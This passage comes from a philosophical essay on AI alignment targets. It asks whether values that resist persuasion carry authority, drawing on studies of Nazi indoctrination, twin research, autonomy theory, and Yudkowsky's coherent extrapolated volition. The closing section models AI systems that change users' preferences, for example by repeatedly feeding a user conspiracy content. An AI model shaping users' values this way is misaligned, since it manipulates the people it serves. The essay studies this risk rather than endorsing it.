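From 1933 to 1945, the Nazi regime tried to make German children hate Jews. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) describes how racial doctrine was taught throughout the school curriculum and in the Hitler Youth, where it took up 45 of the 105 pages in the official training handbook. The paper quotes Alfons Heck, who later became a high-ranking member of the Hitler Youth, on being five or six: "We swallowed our daily dose of nationalistic instruction as naturally as our morning milk."

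To find out whether this had a lasting effect, Voigtländer and Voth used German social surveys from 1996 and 2006. Their sample contained about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents. They counted people as committed anti-Semites for giving one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions. The questions were whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they share the blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims.

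About 4% of the sample met this test, compared with about 10% of people born in the 1930s. The share among people born in the 1930s was more than twice that among people born in the 1920s or 1940s, and almost three times that among people born after 1950. After controlling for sex, education, views of the economy and features of the town, Voigtländer and Voth estimated a gap of 5.8 percentage points between people born in the 1930s and everyone else.

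Members of this generation were between 6 and 15 when the war ended. By the time of the surveys, they had lived for at least fifty years in a country where schools, newspapers and laws condemned what the Nazis had taught them. Most didn't hold these extreme views, and many may have dropped them. But those who did had resisted decades of persuasion. If resistance were a sign that a value was uninfluenced, we would have to conclude that Nazi teaching hadn't shaped these people's hatred of Jews.

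Voigtländer and Voth can tell us where resistant attitudes came from, but they cannot tell us how the resistance works because they did not test how anyone responded to a new message.

### Other explanations of the gap

Some of the 5.8-point gap probably reflects the fact that anti-Semitism is generally higher among people born earlier, since the regressions behind it do not include age. When Voigtländer and Voth compared only people born before 1950, the gap fell to 3.9 points. Ageing does not easily explain the remaining gap, because people born in the 1940s were only about ten years younger than those born in the 1930s but less than half as likely to be committed anti-Semites.

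People born in the 1920s also grew up partly under the Nazis, and on a broader measure that averages seven questions, they too were more anti-Semitic than other generations. But only the women in this group were more likely to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth argue that the most fanatical of the men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which lost an especially large share of its soldiers. As evidence, they found that fewer men of that age survived into the sample in towns with more anti-Semitic activity.

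This explanation is plausible, but if war deaths lowered the figure for people born in the 1920s, that figure isn't evidence that older Germans in general were less extreme. That leaves only those born around the 1910s as a comparison group who grew up before the Nazis. They were about 80 or older in 1996, so there were probably few of them to interview.

Many children of the 1930s also lived through bombing, hunger, the loss of a father and foreign occupation at about the same age. A comparison between generations can't separate the effects of these experiences from those of Nazi schooling. This generation may also have been no more anti-Semitic than neighbouring generations, only more willing to admit it to an interviewer. Even then, the other generations would have had to learn to keep quiet in a way that this one didn't.

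Except for ageing, these alternatives would not help a defender of the uninfluenced core, because they replace one outside influence with another. There is no reason to believe that Germans born in the 1930s were innately more hostile to Jews than their older and younger siblings, which is the only other explanation that would help.

A comparison between towns supports the role of indoctrination more directly. From the 1890s, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme ran in German elections and won more than 40% of the vote in some districts. Voigtländer and Voth found that the gap between the generations was larger in places where these parties had done well before 1914. They estimate, with controls, that people born in the 1930s were 4.3 points more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites in towns where the parties had won no votes, and about 8.3 points more likely where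 the parties had averaged 10% of the vote.

They found no such relationship with the number of radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members per head in each town. From this they infer that schools and youth organisations were probably the main influence. This is an inference by elimination, because those institutions reached children everywhere and left no unaffected town for comparison.

### The same broadcasts in different towns

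Radio did affect how adults behaved at the time. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2013) studied the effects of two abrupt changes in what German radio broadcast. It carried almost no politics before 1929, news with a mild slant against the Nazis from 1929 to 1932, and Nazi propaganda from early 1933. The researchers calculated each place's signal strength from the position and power of the transmitters, then compared places with good and poor reception.

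In the September 1930 election, the Nazi vote grew less where radio reception was better. By the March 1933 election, five weeks after Hitler became chancellor and took over the radio, it was growing more in those places. The takeover had a modest effect, adding about 1.2 percentage points to the Nazis' national vote. Adena and colleagues also estimate that Nazi party membership would have been 13% lower in 1933 without radio propaganda.

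They then looked at expressions of anti-Semitism, including the letters that ordinary Germans wrote to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938, and the number of Jews deported from each place. The effect of radio depended on what had happened there during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, when people in many German towns murdered their Jewish neighbours. Better reception was associated with more anti-Semitic acts under the Nazis in places that had such a pogrom, and with fewer in places that had a Jewish community at the time but no pogrom.

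Adena and colleagues conclude that at least part of the propaganda's effect was persuasion, which succeeded with some audiences and backfired with others. Propaganda can also encourage such acts without changing anyone's mind, by showing people who already hate Jews that nobody will punish them, but, as the researchers point out, this can't explain why it had the opposite effect in some towns. Their evidence is about what people did rather than what they privately valued, and the two can differ a lot in a dictatorship.

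Coppock's experiments found no such backfire. He mostly tested policy arguments on people who were free to disagree, whereas listeners in 1935 were hearing messages from a regime they may already have feared or despised. The two findings can therefore both be right, though the German one depends on comparisons between towns that researchers did not assign at random.

People in different towns heard the same broadcasts and responded in opposite ways. This comes closer than any other evidence in this section to showing a filter at work. If the filter were just part of human nature, people should have responded similarly everywhere, so the difference must have come from something people in those towns already had.

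### Where the predispositions came from

Mercier takes findings like these to mean that propaganda works only on people who are already disposed to agree with it. Goebbels, the Nazi minister of propaganda, apparently held a similar view. Voigtländer and Voth cite his principle that propaganda must broadly fit what its audience already thinks, and they believe their results support it.

The estimates for children fit less well with Mercier's principle that persuasion works only on people already predisposed to accept it. Even in towns where anti-Semitic parties had won no votes, the generation of the 1930s was 4.3 points more likely to hold extreme views. Some of these towns may have had anti-Semitic residents but no anti-Semitic candidate, since Voigtländer and Voth counted a missing candidate as zero votes. Still, predisposition seems more likely to have strengthened the effect of the teaching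 than to have been necessary for it. Mercier's principle may hold fairly well for adults who listen to the radio but much less well for six-year-olds at school.

Even if he is right about everyone, we have to ask how people in some towns came to be predisposed and people in others did not. Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, traced local attitudes over more than a century. Towns that voted for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1933 still had more residents with negative views of Jews in 1996 and 2006. The old votes predicted the attitudes of people born after 1950 about as well as those of people born around 1910. In the later paper, they divided places into thirds by their pre-1914 votes and found that nearly 8% of people in the top third were committed anti-Semites, compared with just over 2% in the bottom third.

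Nobody surveyed in 2006 had voted in 1890, so the attitude must have passed from one generation to the next. Voigtländer and Voth looked for evidence of how. Attitudes matched the old votes more closely among people whose families all agreed about foreigners, and among people whose friends all agreed. The attitude persisted less where many Germans expelled from eastern Europe had settled after the war. The authorities had sent them wherever housing was still standing, so their arrival had little to do with local opinion.

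Neither of these findings rules out the possibility that families passed on the attitude in their genes, since genes would also run in families and be diluted by newcomers. But Voigtländer and Voth also examined the children of immigrants, who presumably had few ancestors in the town. Old anti-Semitism had persisted where these people's views had moved toward those of their German neighbours, and was markedly weaker where they hadn't. This is what we would expect if people learn from those around them. The evidence is indirect, since towns where newcomers conform may differ from others in many ways.

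Other traditions protected children. Growing up under the Nazis had much less effect in areas where left-wing parties had been strong. A boy whose father and uncles were Social Democrats would presumably have compared what his teacher said about Jews with what he had heard at home. The beliefs he used to judge his teacher's claims helped him resist them, but he got those beliefs from his family in much the same way as other boys got theirs.

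We should be careful about tracing these attitudes back to 1349. A pogrom that year may have started a local tradition of hatred, or it may have been an early sign of something else about the town, such as its trade or its rulers, that lasted just as long. In either case, the towns had different histories, and the same broadcasts drove their attitudes further apart, as the grandmother's and teacher's messages did with Ida and Nora. But even attitudes that last for centuries can be influenced. Voigtländer and Voth found less anti-Semitism in the former British and Soviet zones of occupation than in the American and French ones. They attribute this to how the occupiers dealt with former Nazis. Concentrating on major offenders seems to have worked better than punishing large parts of the population, which made them resentful.

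The prejudice may have an innate basis. Voigtländer and Voth mention studies from several countries in which preschool children already favoured their own group and disliked others. If that tendency is universal, it could have made the Nazis' task easier. But it can't explain why German children saw Jews as outsiders, when Jewish families had lived in Germany for centuries.

### The case from twins

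The best argument for innate sources comes from comparing identical twins with fraternal twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins agree about politics more than fraternal twins do, genes may be the reason.

Suppose the political attitudes of identical twins correlate at 0.6 and those of fraternal twins at 0.4. In the simplest version of the method, researchers double the difference to get a heritability of 0.4, meaning that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in the population. The upbringing that twins share accounts for another 20%, and everything else, including survey errors, accounts for the remaining 40%. Published estimates of the heritability of political attitudes vary with the question, the country and the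 method, but are commonly between roughly a third and a half.

If that is right, some part of Kiley and Vaisey's personal constant is genetic, which gives the untouched-core reading some support. It would also help explain why children from the same home can grow up to disagree so much. A defender could add that genes continue to act throughout life, so people would tend to return to the same position after a temporary change.

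The estimates depend on the assumption that identical twins don't have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins. But people often treat identical twins more alike, and the twins may also spend more time together and copy each other more. Any extra agreement that results would count as genetic, which would make heritability look too high. Heritability could also look too low, because spouses tend to share political views, and so fraternal twins may inherit more of the same relevant genes than the method assumes.

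Even an accurate estimate would not cleanly separate genes from influence, because genes can affect people's views by making some influences more appealing. A girl may inherit an anxious temperament, find comfort in a strict church, and learn there that divorce is wrong. Her identical twin would probably do the same. Researchers using this method would attribute their shared view to their genes, although neither sister would have held it without the church. Twin studies of attitudes also measure what positions people hold, not how they respond to a message. To learn whether the way people filter messages is heritable, researchers would have to show the same messages to identical and fraternal twins and see whether identical twins' views changed more alike.

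Twin studies also can't detect an influence that changes everyone in a generation equally, because heritability describes differences between people within a population and twins are always the same age. Germans born in the 1930s scored about 0.35 points higher than others on Voigtländer and Voth's broad seven-point measure of anti-Semitism. If Nazi schooling had added 0.35 points to the score of every child of that generation, the correlations between twins would not have changed. Researchers who studied only twins of that generation would have calculated the same heritability as without the schooling and found no effect of the schools.

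## Whether values that came from influence can carry authority

People's firmest attitudes seem to owe a good deal to parents, schools and neighbours. That isn't enough reason to design an AI system that doesn't serve them. A value carries authority if the fact that someone holds it gives other people a reason to respect it or act on it, and many learned values seem to do so. Many Quakers learned pacifism from other Quakers, and a government that excuses them from fighting doesn't ask whether they thought of it themselves. We would be more hesitant to respect the values of a recruit whose commander had beaten him until he valued obedience above everything else. So the origin of a value seems to matter sometimes, but it is hard to say when.

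### Three meanings of "uninfluenced"

Someone who calls a value uninfluenced could mean that:

- no outside cause had any part in forming it
- a particular source had no part in forming it
- no outside cause formed it by illegitimate means, such as lies, threats or brainwashing.

These come apart in simple cases. Suppose that Ida and Nora's grandmother and teacher were both honest with them.

| Value | Free of all influence | Free of the grandmother's influence | Free of illegitimate influence |
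|---|---|---|---|
| Ida's loyalty to family | no | no | yes |
| Nora's fairness to strangers | no | yes | yes |
| A man's devotion to a cult that hid his family's letters | no | yes | no |

We can say fairly easily what it means to exclude a particular source of influence, because we can at least imagine the same life without it. But excluding a source is only as useful as our reason for doing so. Nora's grandmother had no influence on her value, but that doesn't make it worthier than Ida's unless the grandmother did something wrong. Sometimes the source's own interests give us a reason. A lawyer shouldn't suggest being named in a client's will, and a designer might exclude an AI system's own influence on similar grounds.

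### Why nobody chooses all of their values

Suppose Ida, at thirty, thinks hard about whether to go on putting family first. She decides to, because she values gratitude and her family has done a lot for her. She has chosen her loyalty in some sense, but she used gratitude to choose it. If she also chose gratitude, she must have used some other value to do so, and so on back to early childhood, when she had not yet chosen anything.

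Strawson (1994) uses a regress like this in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. When we act for a reason, what we do depends on how we are mentally. To be truly responsible for our actions, we would have to be responsible for how we are, which means we would have to have consciously chosen to be that way. But nobody can make a reasoned choice without already having some principles of choice, such as preferences, values and ideals, which he calls P1. To be responsible for P1, we would have to have chosen it using an earlier set, P2, and so on, and nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices.

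He also gives a plainer version. Heredity and early experience make us what we are at the start. We can change ourselves later, but how we try to change and how far we succeed depend on what heredity and experience have already made of us. Chance may play a part too, but a random event doesn't make anyone responsible for its results.

Strawson is writing about an extreme kind of responsibility, the kind that would make sense of eternal punishment in hell. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, replies that Strawson's argument is unsound and that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the idea that responsibility requires self-creation. We don't need to settle this dispute, because our point is only that people can't create themselves. Ida's earliest values came from something other than Ida's choices.

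A defender of the uninfluenced core could reply that some of a person's values came from her genes, which are not an outside influence. But genes probably supply tendencies, such as enjoying company, more directly than they supply values, such as honesty in public officials. Copp, in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, suggests that we might have had no values at all if our society, family and friends had not shaped them. The best reason for objecting to influence is also that it leaves people with values they didn't choose, and this objection applies equally to genes, since nobody chooses those either.

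If a designer excludes every value that came from outside or that the person didn't choose, there will be no values left to serve. To say that some values have more authority than others because of their origin, the designer has to object to particular sources or methods of influence.

### The self that upbringing makes

In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005), the philosopher Robert Noggle compares a person to a state, which can lose control to a foreign army or a usurper at home. An addiction or implanted desire can act like a usurper because it doesn't come from the person's own goals, values and beliefs. We then have to ask what made those goals and values her own.

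Noggle, as Abdullayeva (2020) explains in *Educating for Autonomy*, rejects the requirement that an authentic value, one that is really the person's own, must come from an earlier authentic value. Under that requirement, the first authentic value could only come from a self that created itself, which would have to exist before it existed. Noggle thinks a self forms gradually as a child's attitudes become stable and she learns to reflect on them. He counts this initial self as authentic however it came about. It remains authentic through later changes if they come from the person's own need to resolve tensions among her attitudes, as when someone stops believing in God because of the amount of suffering in the world.

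In one example, a crime boss raises his son Edgar to be violent and selfish. In another, Olivia's parents teach her that women are naturally subservient, and her deepest aspiration is to be a housewife. Noggle accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that these values are authentic, because neither child had an earlier self for the upbringing to suppress. He thinks brainwashing an adult is different because it destroys an existing self.

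Abdullayeva objects that Olivia can't be autonomous if she is unable to resist her desire to submit. She suggests that a child's early values are neither authentic nor inauthentic until the child can assess them. This seems right about small children, but it postpones the problem, since Olivia will eventually assess her values and may well like them.

On Noggle's account, Ida's loyalty and Nora's fairness could both be authentic, even though the order of two conversations decided which twin got which value. A value can therefore be path-dependent and still be someone's own. But Noggle also insists that we can be outraged at what Edgar's father did, and that a self can be both authentic and morally defective. Edgar's cruelty may be entirely his own, but nobody should help him act on it.

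People can also acquire new values. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts the regress to this case. If a new value continues the old ones, the person is only working out who she already was. If it doesn't, the change isn't her own doing. Callard's solution is that the dependence can be teleological, or directed toward a goal. A woman who sits through concerts because she hopes to love music one day is guiding herself by a value she doesn't fully have yet. If this is possible, her own effort can help make the value hers, even if a friend first talked her into going.

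### Present approval and past manipulation

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts who crave the same drug. One hates his craving, and the other is glad of it. On Frankfurt's view, the two men differ in what they want to want. Theories of this kind are called structural because they treat a desire or value as someone's own if it fits with their present attitudes toward it, regardless of how they acquired it.

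Most settled values would pass. Ida, at 8, for example, approves of putting family first. Frankfurt later required only that a person be satisfied with her desires, meaning that she has no tendency to change them. That comes close to the definition of a fixed point, so on his view, discovering that people's values are fixed points would not threaten those values' authority.

Structural theories also help a designer handle cases where people's reactions conflict with their own wishes. A woman who grew up among racists may still flinch when she sees a mixed-race couple, and wish that she didn't. An AI system that learned her values from her reactions would act on the flinch, but on a structural theory it should act on her wish not to flinch.

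It isn't obvious, though, why approval should have more authority than the desire it approves of. If a desire needs the backing of a further desire, the further desire seems to need backing too. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that we need a better reason for ending this series than being too tired or unwilling to continue. Taylor (2015), in *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive*, finds the same problem in theories that require an agent to sanction her actions, because sanctioning is itself an action. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that no procedure of rational reflection makes people autonomous, and that autonomy depends instead on whether they act from their substantive commitments.

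But someone else may have planted both a person's commitments and their approval of them. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher levels of desire can never guarantee autonomy, since the higher desires may themselves be the product of indoctrination. In Alfred Mele's best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who values her work above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but wants a life outside the office. Their dean wants more publications and hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values as Ann overnight. Beth wakes up eager to work and, when she reflects on her new values, heartily approves of them.

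If only present attitudes count, Ann and Beth are equally autonomous, which is hard to accept. Testing their resistance to persuasion would not tell them apart either, because Beth's old friends could argue with her for a year and have as little success as they would with Ann.

In historical theories, whether a value is someone's own therefore also depends on how she got it. Hyun's definition of authentic values requires a history free of coercion and manipulation. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a value is someone's own if she didn't resist the process that formed it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to that process. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that stopped her from reflecting. Beth's new values fail this test because she would have fought the dean. The values of Germans who were children in the 1930s would fail it if Nazi schooling had stopped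 them from thinking critically about what they learned.

Ordinary upbringing is harder to judge. If influence is illegitimate whenever it bypasses someone's reasoning, much of every upbringing is illegitimate, because small children can't reason about what adults teach them. Abdullayeva quotes the educational philosopher Richard Peters, who thought that children must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Even the habit of questioning one's values can come from outside. John Stuart Mill got his from the strictly rationalistic education that his father and Jeremy Bentham gave him, and at one point it felt alien to him. After a period of depression, he recommitted himself to utilitarianism, which they had also taught him, but this time on the basis of his own experience.

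An alternative is to judge an upbringing by what it enables the child to do later. Copp accepts that children do not autonomously choose their values, but says socialisation makes them agents capable of autonomy. Abdullayeva relies on Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future. On this view, parents may form a child's values provided she can still live differently when she grows up.

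The four theories give different verdicts on whether a value is the person's own.

| Theory | Ida's loyalty to family | Beth's devotion to work | Olivia's wish to submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: she approves of it now | yes | yes | yes |
| Christman: she would not have resisted its formation | probably | no | only if nothing stopped her from reflecting |
| Noggle: it belongs to her initial self or grew out of it | yes | no | yes |
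| Open future: she is still able to live differently | yes, if she can reconsider | no, if she can't reconsider | no |

If the open-future test is right, extreme resistance can count against a value. Olivia's wish to submit is suspect partly because she couldn't give it up no matter what she learned. But extreme resistance isn't always suspect, since a father who could never bring himself to hurt his daughter isn't a victim of bad upbringing. It seems to matter whether a person can take in a reason against her value and would respond if it were a good one. A persuasion experiment can't easily detect this, because someone who considers an argument and rightly rejects it gets the same score as someone who can't consider it.

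### Values shaped by a lack of options

Values can change without anyone sending a message. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a person's preferences adaptive when they adjust, without her noticing, to what she can have. Open vigilance gives her little protection here, because nobody has told her anything she could check.

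Abdullayeva mentions an extreme version in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. The community in the novel lets its members choose whatever they like, but has conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. They would easily pass Frankfurt's test and would probably ignore a visitor who urged them to want more.

Olivia's aspiration may be partly adaptive. If employers won't hire women for interesting jobs, wanting one would only make her miserable. Elster checks for this by asking what happens when the options change. If employers relent and Olivia tries a job and prefers it to staying at home, she may simply have learned what work is like. But if she went back to despising such jobs as soon as employers excluded women again, her preference would seem to depend on her options. Elster thought people don't normally reverse what they have learned in this way.

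Her preference might therefore survive every argument she ever hears and still change within a month of her starting work. A new opportunity bypasses Mercier's filter entirely and can change preferences that no campaign could. This seriously limits the use of messages to find out what people really value.

Some adjustments to a lack of options are healthy. If a runner loses a leg and comes to love chess, his friends have no reason to discount that love. Olivia's case is different because other people decided to keep her out of work, whereas nobody could give the runner his leg back. Anyone who serves her wish to stay at home without offering her anything else makes it easier for those people to keep her out.

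### Learning where a value came from

Knowing that a conviction depends on an accident can make it feel less secure. G. A. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford, as he had, mostly accepted a sharp distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on facts. Those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. He believed he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard, and this disturbed him.

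*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) begins with everyday versions of this worry, such as the accusation that you believe something only because you are a liberal or a Christian. Such influences are so common that some philosophers doubt whether many of our beliefs are justified, while others doubt that there is anything to worry about. *The Archimedean Urge* gives the usual reason for not worrying, which is that everything we believe depends on contingent facts about us, including where and when we were born. If contingency alone discredited a belief, it would discredit all of them.

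Roger White argued in 2010 that the cause of a belief adds little to the problem. In his view, Cohen should be troubled that able people at Harvard disagree with him, and this would be just as troubling if he knew nothing about why. Vavova takes a middle position, that evidence of an irrelevant influence is sometimes, but not always, evidence of error. A girl who learned the multiplication table from a bad-tempered teacher needn't doubt it, because any competent teacher would have taught her the same thing.

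Ida has more reason for doubt. Suppose there is a right answer about family and strangers, and imagine 100 pairs of twins who ended up with opposite answers because each heard a different adviser first. At most one twin in each pair can be right, so at most half of the twins are. If Ida knows only that she is one of these twins, she shouldn't be more than 50% confident that her answer is right. She may feel that her reasons are better than Nora's, but Nora feels the same about her own.

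This doesn't oblige Ida to give up her value. Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning that an irrelevant influence shaped a belief worries a person but doesn't justify giving the belief up. The person then has a practical reason to address the worry. Ida might spend time with people who put strangers first, to find out whether they neglect their families as badly as she supposes.

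If there is no right answer about values, Ida can't have missed it, and this kind of debunking is much weaker. The origin of her values may still matter to her. If her grandmother told her that strangers always cheat, and Ida learned that this was false, she might care less about putting family first. She may also simply dislike the idea that her loyalty depends on whose turn it was to speak.

### When the filter judges its own origins

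Each of these tests relies at some point on the person's own judgement of whether she approves of the value, would have resisted its formation, or would keep it after learning its source. But past influence helped form the standards she judges by.

If someone asks Ida, whose view is at 8, whether her grandmother brought her up well, she compares what her grandmother taught her with what she now accepts, and approves because they match. The teacher's view is 6 points away from hers, and she ignores it. Nora approves of the teacher in the same way. A researcher who asked both twins would find that each fully approves of her own upbringing, even though the two upbringings were opposite. Edgar, too, may be grateful to his father for toughening him up.

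Approval is therefore weak evidence that an influence was legitimate. Suppose that 95% of people with a fair upbringing approve of how they were raised, and so do 90% of people who grew up under indoctrination. Learning that someone approves then multiplies the odds that her upbringing was fair by 0.95 / 0.90, or only about 1.06, while learning that she disapproves multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.10, which halves them. These figures are invented, but whenever nearly everyone in both groups approves, disapproval can be much stronger evidence than approval.

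People sometimes turn against what they learned. Mill came to find his habits alien, and Maio and Olson's participants changed their values after just analysing their reasons for them. So a person's approval of what she learned means more if she might well have refused it.

Learning where a value came from can create such circumstances. A man who distrusts people from the next valley may stop when he discovers that his uncle invented the stories about them. But this works only on values that depend on a mistake about their origin. Edgar's values don't, because he knows exactly how his father raised him and is proud of it.

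Exposure to alternatives is a more demanding test, but it is harder to run fairly, because exposure strong enough to test a value may also be strong enough to replace it. If someone argues for 2, Ida ignores the argument, so mere exposure proves little. Gradual steps, as we saw, could move her from 8 to about 3.1 if her grandmother stays silent. Ida may then have discovered what she really values, or someone may have manipulated her. The same technique would move Nora from 2 to about 6.9, so the twins would nearly change places. Neither twin's original value survives the test, which suggests that both values depended on the company each twin kept. It doesn't follow that the new values are any more authentic.

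Agreement among people with different histories avoids some of this difficulty. If Ida and Nora both think that cruelty is wrong, that conviction doesn't depend on which adviser spoke first. Their agreement is better evidence the more their histories differ. But people who disagree about almost everything may still share an influence, even if it is only their evolutionary past. Requiring agreement would also exclude values that only some traditions have discovered or preserved. Some of these are very good, such as the presumption of innocence, which would have failed this test for much of history.

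It may be more useful to look for agreement about methods of influence. Ida and Nora would each reject the other's values, but both could object to an adviser who lied, threatened them or hid the other adviser's letters. A list of methods that people with opposed values all consider illegitimate would depend less on any one person's filter than her approval of her own upbringing does. People might not agree about every method, and Spartan and Quaker parents would probably have disagreed about beating a child for showing fear.

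### Reflection under better conditions

We could ask what people would value after thinking much longer and better than they do, instead of what they approve of now. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described one way to improve moral views. We compare our judgements about particular cases with general principles, and revise one or the other until they fit together. He called the result reflective equilibrium. It is like a fixed point, except that the person's own reasoning has stopped changing her views, while other people's messages might still change them.

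*Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* discusses whether the method can produce large changes in a person's views. Supporters of the method say it isn't particularly conservative. The worry is that people won't make large but necessary revisions unless something outside their present views prompts them to. If most of Ida's judgements about cases came from her grandmother, the principles that fit them best may just be a tidier version of her grandmother's outlook.

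In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a far more ambitious kind of reflection as the alignment target for an extremely powerful AI system. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. The system would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where the resulting wishes agreed.

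This process doesn't remove past influence. In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his earlier decision, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as something Fred wants. Other people may well have taught Fred his principle about hatred, but the process keeps that principle and uses it to correct his decision.

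Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, considers what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had needed to program a superintelligent machine. They would have been foolish to build in their own values permanently. But they couldn't have told it to adopt whatever people would think in a thousand years, because the machine would affect what people thought, and without its help people might have damaged their minds by accident. Arbital instead counts a change of values as progress if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better, which in effect treats these influences as legitimate.

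The method also gives weight to how strongly people hold their values after reflection. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one in 60%. This can protect minorities and those who depend on them. Arbital's example is a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals, whom an indifferent majority shouldn't be able to override. But successful indoctrination also produces strong, clear preferences. Unless reflection weakens them, this rule would favor whoever had indoctrinated people most thoroughly.

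### Who decides what counts as reflection

The same circularity arises when we ask which kind of reflection to use. Yudkowsky wants our wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". If we go by what Edgar wishes now, he may choose a process that never questions his father. If we go by what he would wish after reflecting, we must already have chosen a kind of reflection. His later approval wouldn't help us choose, because almost any process that changes his values could also make him approve of the change, just as Beth's brainwashers made her approve of hers overnight.

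Yudkowsky admits that programmers have to write an initial definition of what it means to extrapolate someone's wishes, which the system would then use to look for a better one. He says that different satisfactory starting definitions might lead to different "self-consistent attractors", or they might all lead to much the same place. The system could compare the attractors to see whether one obviously stood out. If the definitions do lead to different places, the result may depend on which one the programmers chose.

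### When the order of reflection changes the result

Even a single method of reflection can give several answers. Suppose the twins have a cousin, Vera, who starts at 5 and has the same filter. She reads three essays, which argue for 2, 5 and 8, and finishes them all, so she will have read the same things whatever order she chooses.

| Order of the essays | Vera's value after reading them once | After rereading them many times in that order |
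|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 8 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 2, 8, 5 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 8, 2, 5 | 5.75 | 6 |
| 8, 5, 2 | 5.75 | 6 |
| 5, 8, 2 | 6.5 | 7 |

More reading makes the problem slightly worse, because the possible results cover 3 points of the scale after one reading and 4 after many. So it may be a mistake to hope that people would agree with themselves if they reflected for long enough, at least if reflection doesn't change their filter.

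We could give Vera a better filter. If she weighed her starting view and every essay equally, as the Bayesian twins did with their messages, she would finish at 5 whatever order she read the essays in. Another rule might count the best-argued essay twice. If that were the essay for 8, she would finish at 5.6, again in any order. Both rules make order irrelevant, but someone has to choose the rule for her, and that person becomes one of the influences on her values.

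Reflection can still be useful when its result depends on order. Vera always ends up between 3 and 7, so an AI system that always put strangers first (0) or always put family first (10) would go against every version of her. Where all the routes agree, we don't need to know which is best. Arbital treats disagreement between people in a similar way. The system should protect everyone from being killed by a rogue machine, since nearly everyone would want that on reflection, but it shouldn't interfere with their choice of pizza toppings.

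Yudkowsky is also cautious about results that people can't yet understand. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that make no sense to us, he thinks the system should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but needn't encourage anyone to fill their life with them. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about. For Vera, the same caution would mean not permanently ruling out either a life near 3 or a life near 7.

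Between those limits, the essays and her filter don't determine a single answer. Vera could look at what she would become by each route and decide which version to follow. She would be making a choice rather than discovering a value she already had. As Strawson would point out, other people helped form the values she would use to choose, but that is true of every other choice we normally respect.

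Yudkowsky partly allows for this, since he wants the system to keep options open and wait when humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet. But Vera's relatives, teachers and friends would keep influencing her while it waited, so the system would still need to judge which of their methods were legitimate.

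## What an AI system would do if it served the resistant values

Suppose a designer builds an AI system that serves whichever values resist change, without judging how people came by them. Two such systems could treat the same person in opposite ways, depending on when they recorded her values and whether they can change those values.

### A model in which the system can change the person

Developers often train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that scores each of its actions. In the usual mathematical model, this rule never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change with the person. At each step, the world is in a state s, the person is in a state θ, and the system takes an action that affects the probabilities of the next s and the next θ. Since the person's reward function R_θ depends on her state, an action can change how she will score everything that follows.

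θ includes anything that affects her evaluations, so it covers beliefs and moods as well as values. Often no single way of acting is best by the standards of every state she could reach. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous, because someone has to choose which of her possible standards should count.

Complete resistance would remove the ambiguity. If nothing could move Ida from 8, she would have only one reachable state, and the usual model with a fixed reward function would fit her. This is probably why resistant values are attractive as an alignment target. But the model would be the same whether Ida was born at 8 or her grandmother brought her there.

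Carroll and colleagues, as we saw, measure influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. In symbols, a system influences a person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | the system's policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

They call the right-hand side the natural evolution, although it includes everything her parents, school and newspapers do to her.

If Ida is at a fixed point and would have stayed at 8 anyway, then by this definition, strangely, a system that praises family loyalty to her ten times a day has not influenced her. A system that helped her understand the teacher's view would have influenced her if she moved at all. A rule against influence would therefore let a system reinforce settled values without limit, unless θ also included how firmly people held them.

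### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob is either in his natural state or a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob wants the system to never show him this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants the system to always show it, even if he returns to his natural state.

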